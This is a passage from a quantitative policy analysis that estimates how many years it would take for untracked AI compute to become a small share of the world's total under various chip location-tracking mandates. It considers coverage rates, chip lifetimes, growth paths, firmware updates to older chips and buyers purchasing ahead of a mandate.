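| 95% | 0.8 | 3.2 | never | 5% |
| 90% | 0.9 | never | never | 10% |
| 70% | 1.4 | never | never | 30% |

Tracked chips become the majority after nine months at full coverage and after ten months at 95% coverage. The delay grows after that, and at 95% coverage the untracked share takes 3.2 years to fall to 10%, instead of 2.5, and never falls to 5%. If owners scrapped old chips faster, the times would shorten but the last column would stay the same.

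Small exemptions therefore deserve more attention than they usually get. Exempting the weakest chips, which supplied roughly 5% of past compute, would barely change the date when tracked chips supply most compute, but it could keep the untracked share from ever falling below 5%. Weak chips will probably supply a shrinking share of compute, so the lasting untracked share should be smaller.

### A rule for exports only

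The Chip Security Act leaves out chips that stay inside the United States, so the coverage rate under such a rule depends on where new chips go.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together received 18%. Epoch AI bases these estimates on customs records, which is feasible because plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips.

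The American share is rising and was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch AI data (何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The rest of the world, including China, took 22%. About 3 of those 22 points were probably chips designed by Chinese companies, which an American export rule doesn't cover. If the rule tracked every other chip abroad, including those sold lawfully to China, it would cover about 19% of the total. If it tracked none in China, and China still took a tenth of the total, it would cover 12%.

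Tracked chips never become the majority at either rate. With 19% coverage, the untracked share is still 84% after two years and settles at 81%.

This is a bad result for anyone who wants to know where the world's compute is, but much less of a problem for the Act's own purpose of catching smuggling. That purpose depends on tracking compute in the countries smugglers ship from, where coverage could be nearly complete. Compute in those countries is growing more slowly than the world total because the American share is rising. If compute there doubles every year, untracked chips fall to 10% of it after 3.3 years.

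The exports-only design leaves many chips inside the United States unrecorded. An honest owner would have to add a tracking mechanism before selling any of them abroad. A smuggler would skip this step, and investigators would have no earlier record to show them that the chips were gone.

Coverage might exceed what the law requires, because a designer may find it simpler to put the tracking feature in every chip than to maintain a separate export version. Chips in Texas could then be located in principle, but nobody would be locating them until their owners enrolled them with a service that pings them.

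### All chips from American designers

Lawmakers could instead attach the duty to the designer and require tracking for every AI chip from an American company, wherever it goes. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments by designer for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | Shipments (thousand H100e) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960 | 65.6% |
| Google | 976 | 21.6% |
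| AMD | 226 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132 | 2.9% |

The four American companies supplied 97% of this compute. The true figure is a little lower, because the list leaves out smaller makers such as China's Cambricon. At 97% coverage, the untracked share falls to 10% after 2.9 years and to 5% after 4.2 years.

If the mandate applied only when a designer sells a chip to another company, coverage would drop from 97% to about 71%. Google and Amazon install most of their TPUs and Trainium chips in their own data centres and rent customers time on them, so the mandate would miss nearly all of these chips. Tracked chips would then take 16 months to become the majority instead of nine, and the untracked share could never fall below 29%.

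Chips that their designers keep make up a large part of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all compute sold since 2022 and that about three quarters of Google's holding is TPUs. So around 19% of the world's compute is chips that Google designed and kept. That share isn't shrinking, since the 2 million H100e of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were probably about a quarter of world shipments.

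The distinction between chips that companies keep and chips they sell is also becoming harder to draw. Epoch AI (2026) counts every TPU as owned by Google and every Trainium as owned by Amazon, but plans to revisit this because Broadcom intends to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. A rule that applied only to sales would require tracking for Anthropic's TPUs but not for identical ones owned by Google. However, a lawyer might argue that Broadcom's delivery to Google is also a sale, so the rule would cover both.

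The simplest fix is to apply the duty to the first delivery out of the factory, whoever receives it. Google and Amazon could comply more easily than most, since they know where their own chips are and don't have to trace them through resellers. But others would have to trust a company's inventory of its own chips. The published work on location checks mostly concerns Nvidia's products, so checking TPUs and Trainium chips would require comparable tools from their designers.

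An exports-only rule covers chips that companies keep for their own use better than a sales rule does. If Google moves TPUs to its own data centre in another country, that is an export even though no sale took place.

Some critics object that tracking would drive foreign buyers to Chinese chips, which would lower coverage. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports this argument and notes that Huawei and its peers remain far behind in quality and scale. Their small scale limits the loss of coverage, so the objection is stronger as an argument about American market share. If Huawei had doubled its output in the last quarter of 2025 and sold the extra chips to buyers who disliked tracking, coverage would have been about 94% instead of 97%. That would push the 10% date back by about half a year.

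### A rule that also covers Chinese designers

An international rule could cover the last 3% of new compute, bringing coverage close to 100% on paper. Untracked chips would then fall to 10% of total compute only slightly sooner, in 2.5 years instead of 2.9. The rule matters more for getting them down to 1%, which can't happen if 3% of new compute escapes tracking every year.

Even there, the gain may shrink. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. If Nvidia still makes two thirds of the world's AI compute then, Huawei would make about 0.7%. A rule covering only American designers would then reach the 1% threshold after a little more than six years, compared with five at full coverage. This holds only while Huawei lacks foreign memory and the other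 Chinese makers stay small. Transformer mentions reports that China planned to triple its AI chip production within a year, which would raise the share of compute that the American-only rule misses if shipments elsewhere grew more slowly.

So the case for including Chinese designers depends less on dates than on who holds the missing few per cent. The table compares the designs, again assuming 2.5-fold growth and no retirement.

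| Design of the mandate | Coverage rate | Years to 50% untracked | Years to 10% | Lowest untracked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports only | 12–19% | never | never | 81–88% |
| American designers, only chips sold to others | about 71% | 1.3 | never | 29% |
| American designers, all chips | about 97% | 0.8 | 2.9 | 3% |
| International, all designers | close to 100% | 0.8 | 2.5 | close to 0% |

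### Chips that drop out after delivery

All these rates describe chips on the day of delivery, and some chips will stop being trackable afterwards. Some owners run their chips on networks with no outside connection, often for good security reasons, so those chips can't answer a server's pings. Other checks will fail by accident, for example because of a congested network or a badly configured machine, and some owners will tamper with their chips.

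Tampering is possible but hard to hide. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says the secret key that an Nvidia chip uses to sign its replies is on the chip itself, very small, and difficult to remove without highly specialised tools. An owner could instead delay the replies, but that can only make the chip look as if it might be farther away. The area in which it could be would grow, perhaps to cover the whole globe, and a regulator would find that suspicious in itself.

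These losses compound the gaps in the law. If American designers supply 97% of new compute and 2% of their chips never come under working checks, coverage is 95%. The untracked share then takes 3.2 years to fall to 10% and never falls to 5%, which it would reach in 4.2 years with 97% coverage.

Chips that drop out gradually reduce the tracked share more once growth slows. If 5% of tracked compute drops out each year, the tracked share can reach only about 95% when shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, and 89% when they grow 1.5-fold, as they do from 2029 on the central path.

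It isn't obvious that a chip that has stopped responding should count as untracked. The registry still shows who bought it, and the verification servers may have a record of where it last responded from, which is much more than anyone knows about a chip that was never in the system. These records help only if someone follows up. AI Frontiers describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, as sorely underfunded and doubts that it could act on every alert without more staff.

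### Which checks count

The coverage rate also depends on what the government accepts as tracking, since the Act allows audits and company attestations as well as pings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen's assessment of location checks in October 2026. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about it in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

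CSET compared five categories of method: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and mechanisms that locate a chip. The last category includes satellite positioning, methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and pings. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

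The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and physical inspections would detect per dollar. Inspections did not find more than pings in any of them. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on any single guess about smuggling rates or staff costs, though it does depend on the range of scenarios the team chose. Feldgoise says that pings still have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up leads. The team advises BIS to let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

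A certificate in which a company vouches for its own chips would not meet CSET's criteria, although the June 2026 amendment lets the Commerce Secretary accept one. This could make a large difference because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Suppose a mandate covered all chips from American designers, and these five companies bought 71% of them and all complied by certificate. The mandate would legally cover 97% of new compute, but only 28% of new compute would be under checks that meet CSET's criteria.

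How much this matters depends on what the tracking is for. Microsoft is unlikely to smuggle chips, so for export control its certificate is probably nearly as good as a ping. But under an international limit on training runs, other governments would want evidence that didn't come from American companies.

### Can an update bring older chips in?

A ping-based check may not need new hardware. If chips already sold contain a suitable key, their owners could enable them to answer pings by installing new software or firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip.

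There is good evidence that tracking could be added to recent Nvidia chips. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, notes that Nvidia's public documents describe the on-chip key, and he thinks the update would not be much work. Foster said in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Transformer reports that a delay-based check has worked in a demonstration on H100s, using timing servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, which suggests a government could rent much of what it needs. But the demonstration covered only a few chips with willing operators, and a mandated system would have to work on millions, some of them held by people who want it to fail.

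*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, finds that delay-based checks in software alone seem feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. Transformer, citing IAPS research, reports that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and could take as little as six months. Covering the areas near the world's main data centres would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure would buy about 340 Blackwell chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that could be in place in about a year, which is how long the later versions of the Act allow. Changing the chips' architecture would usually take two or three years.

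Nvidia has since released a tool of this kind. Before its release, unnamed sources in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described it as an optional software update. They said it would use the delay in communication with servers and the chips' confidential computing features, which also let a chip prove its identity. Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as Fleet Intelligence and made it generally available in May 2026. The owner installs a free, open-source program on each server, and the program sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use and workload. Nvidia says the program can only read data and can't switch a chip off.

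In practice the tool covers little of the stock. NVIDIA says it covers over 100,000 chips. The company had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and 100,000 is less than 1.5% even of those. Such low coverage is about what one would expect from an optional tool used mainly to monitor the health of machines.

The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 applies only to cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Compute outside the United States and China is only 18% of the world's total, and these companies own just part of it. Nvidia has also not said when these companies must enrol chips they already own (Antipov, 2026, *Маячок в видеокарте?*, a Russian trade-press article).

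Antipov also reports that Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers cryptographic attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity, only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool can therefore monitor a Hopper chip's condition but can't verify its identity. Yet the demonstration on the H100, a Hopper chip, relied on that kind of proof. The most likely explanation is that the H100 supports attestation and Nvidia hasn't built the feature into Fleet Intelligence for it, but Nvidia hasn't explained the gap.

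The gap for Hoppers would not matter much for a mandate in 2028. The 4 million Hoppers that Nvidia shipped outside China by October 2025 equal about 3% of the legacy stock of 125 million H100e on the central path, and sales since then add somewhat to that share. Blackwell and Rubin will make up a far larger part of the legacy stock, and the signed proof already works for those chips in Nvidia's tool.

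The chip industry's public position is more sceptical. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any mandate, warning that tracking could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately assured him tracking could be done. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Foster didn't ask why the company wasn't adopting such measures voluntarily.

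The association's claim of infeasibility is now hard to defend for Blackwell and Rubin, given what Nvidia sells and has begun to require. The claim is stronger for the wider fleet, which includes chips from other designers, chips at sites without outside connections, and chips whose owners refuse to take part. Foreign owners have reasons to refuse a program that sends operating data to an American company, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips.

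### Who would have to agree

A mandate on new chips gives owners of old chips no reason to install an update that adds tracking, but export licences might. In November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at a server company that does business in Malaysia told Martin (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. BIS could go further and license sales of new chips only to buyers that enrol their old ones.

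Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Because the requirement would apply to running a chip, instead of selling or exporting it, it could cover old chips and chips inside the United States. The bill would change the numbers in this section more than any other proposal so far.

A large update programme is more practical than it sounds because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Google alone holds about a quarter, and could decide by itself whether to enrol it. If the five largest owners enrolled their Nvidia and AMD chips but not their TPUs and Trainium chips, that would add roughly half of the stock. If they enrolled everything, and other owners enrolled a third of the rest, the total would be about 80%. These shares are from the end of 2025 and would hold in 2028 only if ownership stayed about as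 concentrated.

### What the projection gains

The effect of adding old chips is easy to calculate, because it only lowers the starting point. If a fraction f of the legacy stock comes under tracking on mandate day and coverage of new chips is c, the untracked share after t years is

(1 − c) + (c − f)e^(−(g + d)t).

With 2.5-fold growth and no retirement, this gives:

| Legacy compute added on mandate day | Untracked share that day | Years to 10%, full coverage | Years to 10%, 95% coverage | Years to 1%, full coverage |
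|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| A quarter | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Half | 50% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

If the mandate covers all new chips, adding a quarter of the old ones saves about four months at every threshold below 75%. Adding half saves nine months, and adding 80% saves 21. The savings are larger when the stock grows slowly. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, adding half of the old chips would save 20 months.

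The update that adds tracking to old chips doesn't have to be ready when the mandate starts. If half of the old chips get it a year late, the untracked share is higher during that year, but afterward it is the same as if they had been updated at the start. New chips that ship without a tracking feature add to the untracked stock for as long as they last or until someone updates them. A government with limited staff should therefore get the rule for new chips working first.

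Updating old chips can't make up for poor coverage of new ones. Suppose owners enrolled half of the existing stock on the day an exports-only rule covering 19% of new compute took effect. The tracked share of compute would fall from 50% to 24% within two years, because most new compute would go to the United States untracked.

An update programme reduces the amount of untracked compute, which growth in tracked compute cannot do. On the central path, the legacy stock is 125 million H100e on mandate day. Adding half of it to the tracking system leaves 63 million untracked, and adding 80% leaves 25 million. Even 25 million is more than the world had at the end of 2025, and much of it would belong to the owners least willing to cooperate.

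## How many years until untracked compute is small

The central case assumes that from 1 January 2028 a mandate covers every AI chip designed by an American company, wherever it goes, and that 2% of those chips never come under working checks. Coverage is then 95%. It also assumes that the stock on that date is 125 million H100e, shipments double in 2028 and grow 1.5-fold a year after that, chips last five years on average, and nobody adds tracking to old ones.

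On these assumptions, tracked chips supply most of the world's compute by the end of November 2028. The untracked share falls to 10% in early December 2031, 3.9 years after mandate day, but never falls to 5%.

The Chip Security Act as drafted covers only exports, so under it the untracked share would never fall even to 50%.

### Simple cases first

A few simpler cases serve as a check, since each takes only a line or two of algebra. All assume full coverage, and all but the third row assume that the stock grew 2.5-fold per year until mandate day.

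| After mandate day | Years to 50% | Years to 10% | Years to 5% | Years to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.5-fold, no retirement | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| The same, with 20% retired a year | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Steady 3.3-fold growth before and after, no retirement | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Shipments grow 1.5-fold a year, no retirement | 0.9 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Shipments stay flat, no retirement | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21 | 108 |
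| Shipments stay flat, with 20% retired a year | 0.8 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 |

The first three rows come from the steady formula. In the fourth, the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year without retirement on mandate day, so new chips are arriving at a yearly rate of ln 2.5 = 0.916 times its size. If that rate then grows 1.5-fold a year, tracked compute after t years is 0.916 × (1.5^t − 1)/ln 1.5 times the legacy stock. The untracked share falls to 10% when tracked compute reaches nine times the legacy stock, which takes 4.0 years.

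If shipments stay flat, tracked compute after t years is 0.916t times the legacy stock, and it reaches nine times that stock after 9.8 years. The table of chip lifetimes above gave 15 years for flat shipments because it held them at their average over the last year before the mandate, 60% of the stock a year. This table holds them at the faster pace they had reached by the day of the mandate.

The formula can also be compared with a real case, in which Nvidia's Hopper chips took over from older generations much as tracked chips would take over from untracked ones. By Epoch AI's figures, the older generations supplied 97% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 23% in the last quarter of 2024. With that total growing 2.3-fold a year, the formula gives the same drop over those seven quarters.

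The fit was worse at earlier dates. The older chips should have fallen to half by the end of 2023 but were still at 51% in the first quarter of 2024, partly because Nvidia kept selling its older A100s for a while after the H100 came out. If a mandate let makers sell off old designs, the untracked share would probably also fall later than predicted.

### The central case step by step

The central case needs the cohort method, which starts from deliveries by year, because growth slows and chips of different ages retire at different rates. Of the 125 million H100e delivered before mandate day, 75 million date from 2027, 30 million from 2026, 13 million from 2025 and about 7 million from earlier years. After mandate day, makers deliver 150 million in 2028, 225 million in 2029, about 338 million in 2030 and 506 million in 2031.

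The second step is to work out how much of the compute delivered each year is still running on a chosen date. Chips arrive throughout the year, so the calculation counts their age from midyear. The table shows the results for 1 January 2032, in millions of H100e.

| Year delivered | Delivered | Age in years | Still working | Compute left | Untracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and earlier | 7 | 7.5 or more | under 5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
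| 2025 | 13 | 6.5 | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | 30 | 5.5 | 37% | 11 | 11 |
| 2027 | 75 | 4.5 | 63% | 47 | 47 |
| 2028 | 150 | 3.5 | 84% | 126 | 6 |
| 2029 | 225 | 2.5 | 95% | 214 | 11 |
| 2030 | 338 | 1.5 | 99% | 334 | 17 |
| 2031 | 506 | 0.5 | 100% | 506 | 25 |

All compute from before 2028 is untracked, and so is 5% of everything since. The third step is to add up the last two columns, which gives 120 million H100e untracked out of 1,241 million, or 9.6%. Repeating this for every New Year's Day gives the untracked share over time.

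| 1 January | Installed stock | Legacy stock | Newer chips the mandate misses | All untracked compute | Untracked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 122 | 122 | 0 | 122 | 100% |
| 2029 | 267 | 118 | 7 | 125 | 47% |
| 2030 | 480 | 107 | 19 | 126 | 26% |
| 2031 | 790 | 88 | 35 | 123 | 16% |
| 2032 | 1,241 | 61 | 59 | 120 | 9.6% |
| 2033 | 1,898 | 33 | 93 | 126 | 6.7% |
| 2034 | 2,866 | 13 | 143 | 156 | 5.4% |

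The stock starts at 122 million instead of 125 million because some of the older chips are already out of use. The untracked share reaches 10% between two rows of the table, at 3.9 years if it falls at a constant percentage rate within each year.

The untracked share of AI compute falls steadily, but the amount of untracked compute barely changes for five years, because legacy chips retire at almost the same rate as the mandate misses new ones. By the start of 2032, the missed chips make up half of untracked compute. From 2033 they are added faster than legacy chips retire, so the total rises.

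Untracked chips would fall to 10% of AI compute in 2.5 years if total compute grew steadily by 2.5-fold a year, every new chip were tracked and no chips were retired. Slowing growth to the central path lengthens this to 3.8 years. Accounting for the retirement of old chips then shortens it to 3.1 years, and allowing for the 5% of new chips that go untracked lengthens it to 3.9.

### Slower and faster growth

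The next table repeats the calculation on the low and high paths from the section on shipments, all with five-year chip lives.

| Growth path | Coverage rate | Years to 50% | Years to 10% | Years to 5% | Years to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Low | 95% | 1.6 | 4.8 | never | never |
| Central | 100% | 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Central | 97% | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | never |
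| Central | 95% | 0.9 | 3.9 | never | never |
| High | 100% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| High | 95% | 0.7 | 2.9 | never | never |

On the low path, shipments grow only 30% a year, but the untracked share still falls to 10% within five years, in large part because the legacy chips are older when the mandate starts. Chips from 2027 make up 44% of the legacy stock, compared with 60% on the central path, so more of it is near the end of its life.

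The best outside check on these paths is the sales forecasts of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all AI chips. In October 2025, TSMC expected its AI chip revenue to grow at a yearly rate in the mid-40s per cent or higher through 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Unfazed by NVIDIA GPU Curbs in China* (2025). TSMC has since raised the estimate to the mid-to-high 50s for 2024 to 2029, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that "it probably will be higher" (EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026)).

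Growth of 57% a year for five years multiplies revenue by 9.5. If computing power per dollar also improves 30% a year, compute shipped rises about 35-fold, from 5.3 million H100e in 2024 to about 190 million in 2029. For 2029, the low path has 59 million, the central path 225 million and the high path nearly 690 million. TSMC's forecast is therefore a little below the central path, and the company thinks its forecast is too low. The comparison is rough because it assumes that TSMC's share of spending on chips stays the same, and memory makers may well be taking a larger share.

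TSMC is also adding factories at about the right time. According to EconoTimes, one new plant in Taiwan is due to start production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028, while its second Arizona plant is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. This makes it less likely that a shortage of processors would suddenly stop shipment growth when the mandate takes effect.

The later years of the central path are doubtful because growing shipments 1.5-fold a year means raising spending about 15% a year from an already enormous level. If shipments instead stayed at their 2029 level of 225 million, the untracked share would fall to 10% after 4.5 years, about seven months later than in the central case.

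### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Values tried | Years to 50% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of new chips | 100% to 90% | 0.8 to 1.0 | 3.1 to never |
| Old chips brought under tracking | 80% to none | 0 to 0.9 | 1.5 to 3.9 |
| How compute is weighted | See below | 0.4 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
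| Average chip life | 3 to 9 years | 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.0 to 5.1 |
| Growth path | High to low | 0.7 to 1.6 | 2.9 to 4.8 |

Coverage, the share of new chips that are tracked, matters most because it is the only input that can by itself keep the untracked share from ever falling to 10%. The wait is 4.8 years at 92% coverage and 5.5 years at 91%, but at 90% the untracked share gets very close to 10% and stays above it. A government would do better to spend its effort on tracking the last few per cent of new chips than on arguing about how fast the industry will grow.

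The other four inputs each move the date by about two years, and their ranking depends on how wide a range each is given. Growth ranks last in the table partly because shipments still rise in the low path. If shipments stayed at their 2027 level, the date would be 5.6 years away and growth would rank second.

The early figure for weighting applies if every chip delivered from 2028 does five times as much agent work per H100e as every earlier chip. The late figure applies if new chips do only 70% as much useful work as their rated speed implies. It seems more realistic that half the chips delivered in 2027 will already be Nvidia's Rubin or its equal, in which case the 10% date for agent capacity is 3.1 years after mandate day.

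Adding tracking to a quarter of the old chips shortens the time to 3.6 years, and adding it to half shortens it to 3.0. Governments and owners can decide this share, unlike growth or chip lifetimes.

The ranking is different for the date when tracked chips make up most of the world's compute. Growth moves that date by almost a year, while coverage and chip lifetimes barely affect it. The number of chips the industry ships in 2028 is almost the only thing in this section that matters for reaching a majority.

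### Varying the inputs together

Changing one input at a time misses cases where several are worse than expected at once. A small spreadsheet simulation covers these cases by combining three values each for growth, chip life and coverage.

| Input | Unfavourable | Central | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth path | Low (30%) | Central (50%) | High (20%) |
| Average chip life | 9 years (35%) | 5 years (50%) | 3 years (15%) |
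| Coverage of new chips | 92% (25%) | 95% (50%) | 97% (25%) |

The percentages in brackets are judgements of how likely each value is, loosely based on the evidence in the earlier sections. The chip lifetimes average about six years because chips probably last longer than five years during a shortage. Coverage of 97% means that every chip from an American designer comes under working checks, and 92% means that about one in twenty of those chips does not. The simulation excludes weighting because it is a choice about what to measure, and updates to old chips because they are a policy choice.

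The recipe is:

1. List deliveries in millions of H100e. For all paths, use 0.3 in 2022, 1.3 in 2023, 5.3 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. For 2026 and 2027, use 25 and 35 on the low path, 30 and 75 on the central path, and 35 and 110 on the high path.
2. Continue from 2028 with 45.5 on the low path, 150 on the central path and 275 on the high path, then multiply by 1.3, 1.5 or 2.5 each year.
3. For each 1 January after mandate day, multiply each year's deliveries by the fraction still working, which is 1 − NORM.DIST(age, average life, 1.5, TRUE) in a spreadsheet, with age counted from the middle of the delivery year.
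4. Add up everything from before 2028 and the uncovered part of everything since, and divide by the total.
5. Find the two dates between which the result passes 10%, and interpolate by assuming a constant percentage fall.
6. Do this for all 27 combinations and give each one the product of its three chances.

The results, in years to an untracked share of 10%, are these.

| Growth path | Average chip life | 97% coverage | 95% coverage | 92% coverage |
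|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 years | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| High | 5 years | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| High | 9 years | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Central | 3 years | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Central | 5 years | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Central | 9 years | 4.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Low | 3 years | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Low | 5 years | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Low | 9 years | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8.5 |

The weighted median is about 4.4 years, somewhat longer than the central case, because unfavorable inputs lengthen the time more than favorable ones shorten it. About 80% of the weight lies between 2.9 and 6.7 years, and about 73% is below five years.

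Chip life again matters much more when growth is slow. At 95% coverage, increasing chip life from three years to nine adds eight months on the high-growth path and 3.6 years on the low-growth path.

The weakest assumption in this estimate is that the inputs are independent, because whatever slows shipments also affects how long chips last. A supply shortage would make the 7.2-year result more likely than the weights imply, and a collapse in demand would do the same for the 3.6-year result. Readers who are confident that one of these is coming can change the weights accordingly.

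The simulation also takes 8% as the worst shortfall in coverage, which a real mandate could exceed.

### What a year of delay costs

At the growth rate Juniewicz and You measured, each year of delay multiplies the legacy stock by about 2.5. On the central path, the stock grows from 50 million H100e at the start of 2027 to 125 million a year later. After that, growth slows and each further year of delay multiplies the stock by less, though it still adds more untracked compute than the year before.

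| Mandate day | Compute delivered before it (million H100e) | Years from mandate day to 10% | Date of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 50 | 3.4 | mid-2030 |
| 1 January 2028 | 125 | 3.9 | December 2031 |
| 1 January 2029 | 275 | 4.3 | April 2033 |
| 1 January 2030 | 500 | 4.4 | May 2034 |

Delaying the mandate by a year, from 2028 to 2029, adds 16 months to the date when untracked compute becomes small, because tracked chips have to outgrow a larger untracked stock while growth is slower. The delay also leaves more than twice as much compute untracked for as long as those chips last. The 2027 row is only for comparison, as no version of the Act could have taken effect by then.

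Changing the Act's deadline from 180 days to a year increases the amount of untracked compute. On the central path, chips delivered in the half year before the start of 2028 total roughly 45 million H100e, more than twice the world's stock at the end of 2025. A mandate starting in July 2027 would have covered all of these chips.

### Buying ahead of the mandate

Buyers who don't want their chips tracked can take delivery before the mandate begins, and the resulting delay depends on how many months of purchases they can bring forward. Under steady growth without retirement, if all buyers take k months of deliveries early, the legacy stock is as large as it would have been k months later, so every threshold is reached k months later. On the central path, each month brought forward adds a little under two months of delay, because growth is slower after 2028.

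The nearest precedent is the US government's April 2025 export ban on Nvidia's H20, a slowed-down chip made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report in which analysts put H20 sales in 2024 at over $12 billion, or about $3 billion a quarter. In the quarter from February to April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth.

Buyers may not have rushed to get H20s before the ban, even though sales reached $4.6 billion in the spring quarter. Nvidia's sales of AI computing hardware were growing quickly everywhere, and the H20 made up about 13% of them that quarter, the same as China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. If sales to China were only keeping pace with the rest, buyers brought no purchases forward. If the whole increase over the 2024 quarterly average was early buying, it was worth $1.6 billion, or about seven weeks of normal purchases. The ban also fell before the quarter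 ended, so the $4.6 billion may have arrived in little more than two months, which would raise the early buying to as much as two and a half months of normal purchases.

| Early buying | Source of the figure | Delay to the 10% date |
|---|---|---|
| None | H20 kept a steady share of sales | None |
| 7 weeks | All growth over the 2024 average was a rush | 3 months |
| 2.5 months | The same, with sales squeezed into two months | 4 to 5 months |
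| 3 months | A quarter of all 2028 deliveries, as a stress test | 5 months |

Epoch AI's data on the other export ban is too coarse to show a surge. It uses a flat share of about 20% of sales for Nvidia's earlier chips for China until the government banned them in October 2023.

The H20 is an imperfect guide for other reasons too. Its buyers were about to lose the chip altogether, while a tracking mandate would only attach a condition to future chips. Microsoft has no evident reason to pay for chips months early to avoid a location check. But H20 buyers may not have known when a ban would come, whereas buyers facing a mandate with a one-year deadline would know the date and could plan early purchases around it.

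Supply is the stronger limit on early buying. Memory and packaging already hold back production, and a maker who can sell every chip it builds has no spare ones to deliver early. Buyers could still draw down whatever inventory makers and resellers hold, which would speed up some deliveries by weeks. Otherwise, a rush would mostly change which customers get the chips already due for delivery in 2027. The legacy stock would stay about the same size, though more of it might end up with the people the mandate is aimed at.

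Early buying probably delays the 10% date by zero to three months, or by five months in a bad case. Delaying the mandate by a year would push that date back several times as far, which suggests that a legislature shouldn't extend the deadline in the hope of avoiding a rush.

### What it would take to exceed ten years

Poor coverage can do it alone, if the mandate misses 10% or more of new compute.

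With coverage above 90%, untracked compute stays large for long only if several other things go wrong at once. The next table starts from the central estimate of the legacy stock, 125 million H100e, and makes the assumptions progressively worse.

| Shipments after mandate day | Average chip life | Coverage | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at the 2027 level | 5 years | 95% | 5.6 |
| Flat at the 2027 level | 9 years | 95% | 8.9 |
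| Flat at the 2027 level | 9 years | 92% | 9.9 |
| Half the 2027 level | 9 years | 95% | 9.7 |
| Half the 2027 level | 9 years | 92% | 10.6 |
| Flat at the 2027 level | Chips never retire | 95% | 30 |

Untracked compute takes ten years or more to become small only if shipments stop growing or fall, owners keep chips running for about nine years, and the mandate misses about one new chip in twelve. The last row, which leaves out retirement, is only for comparison.

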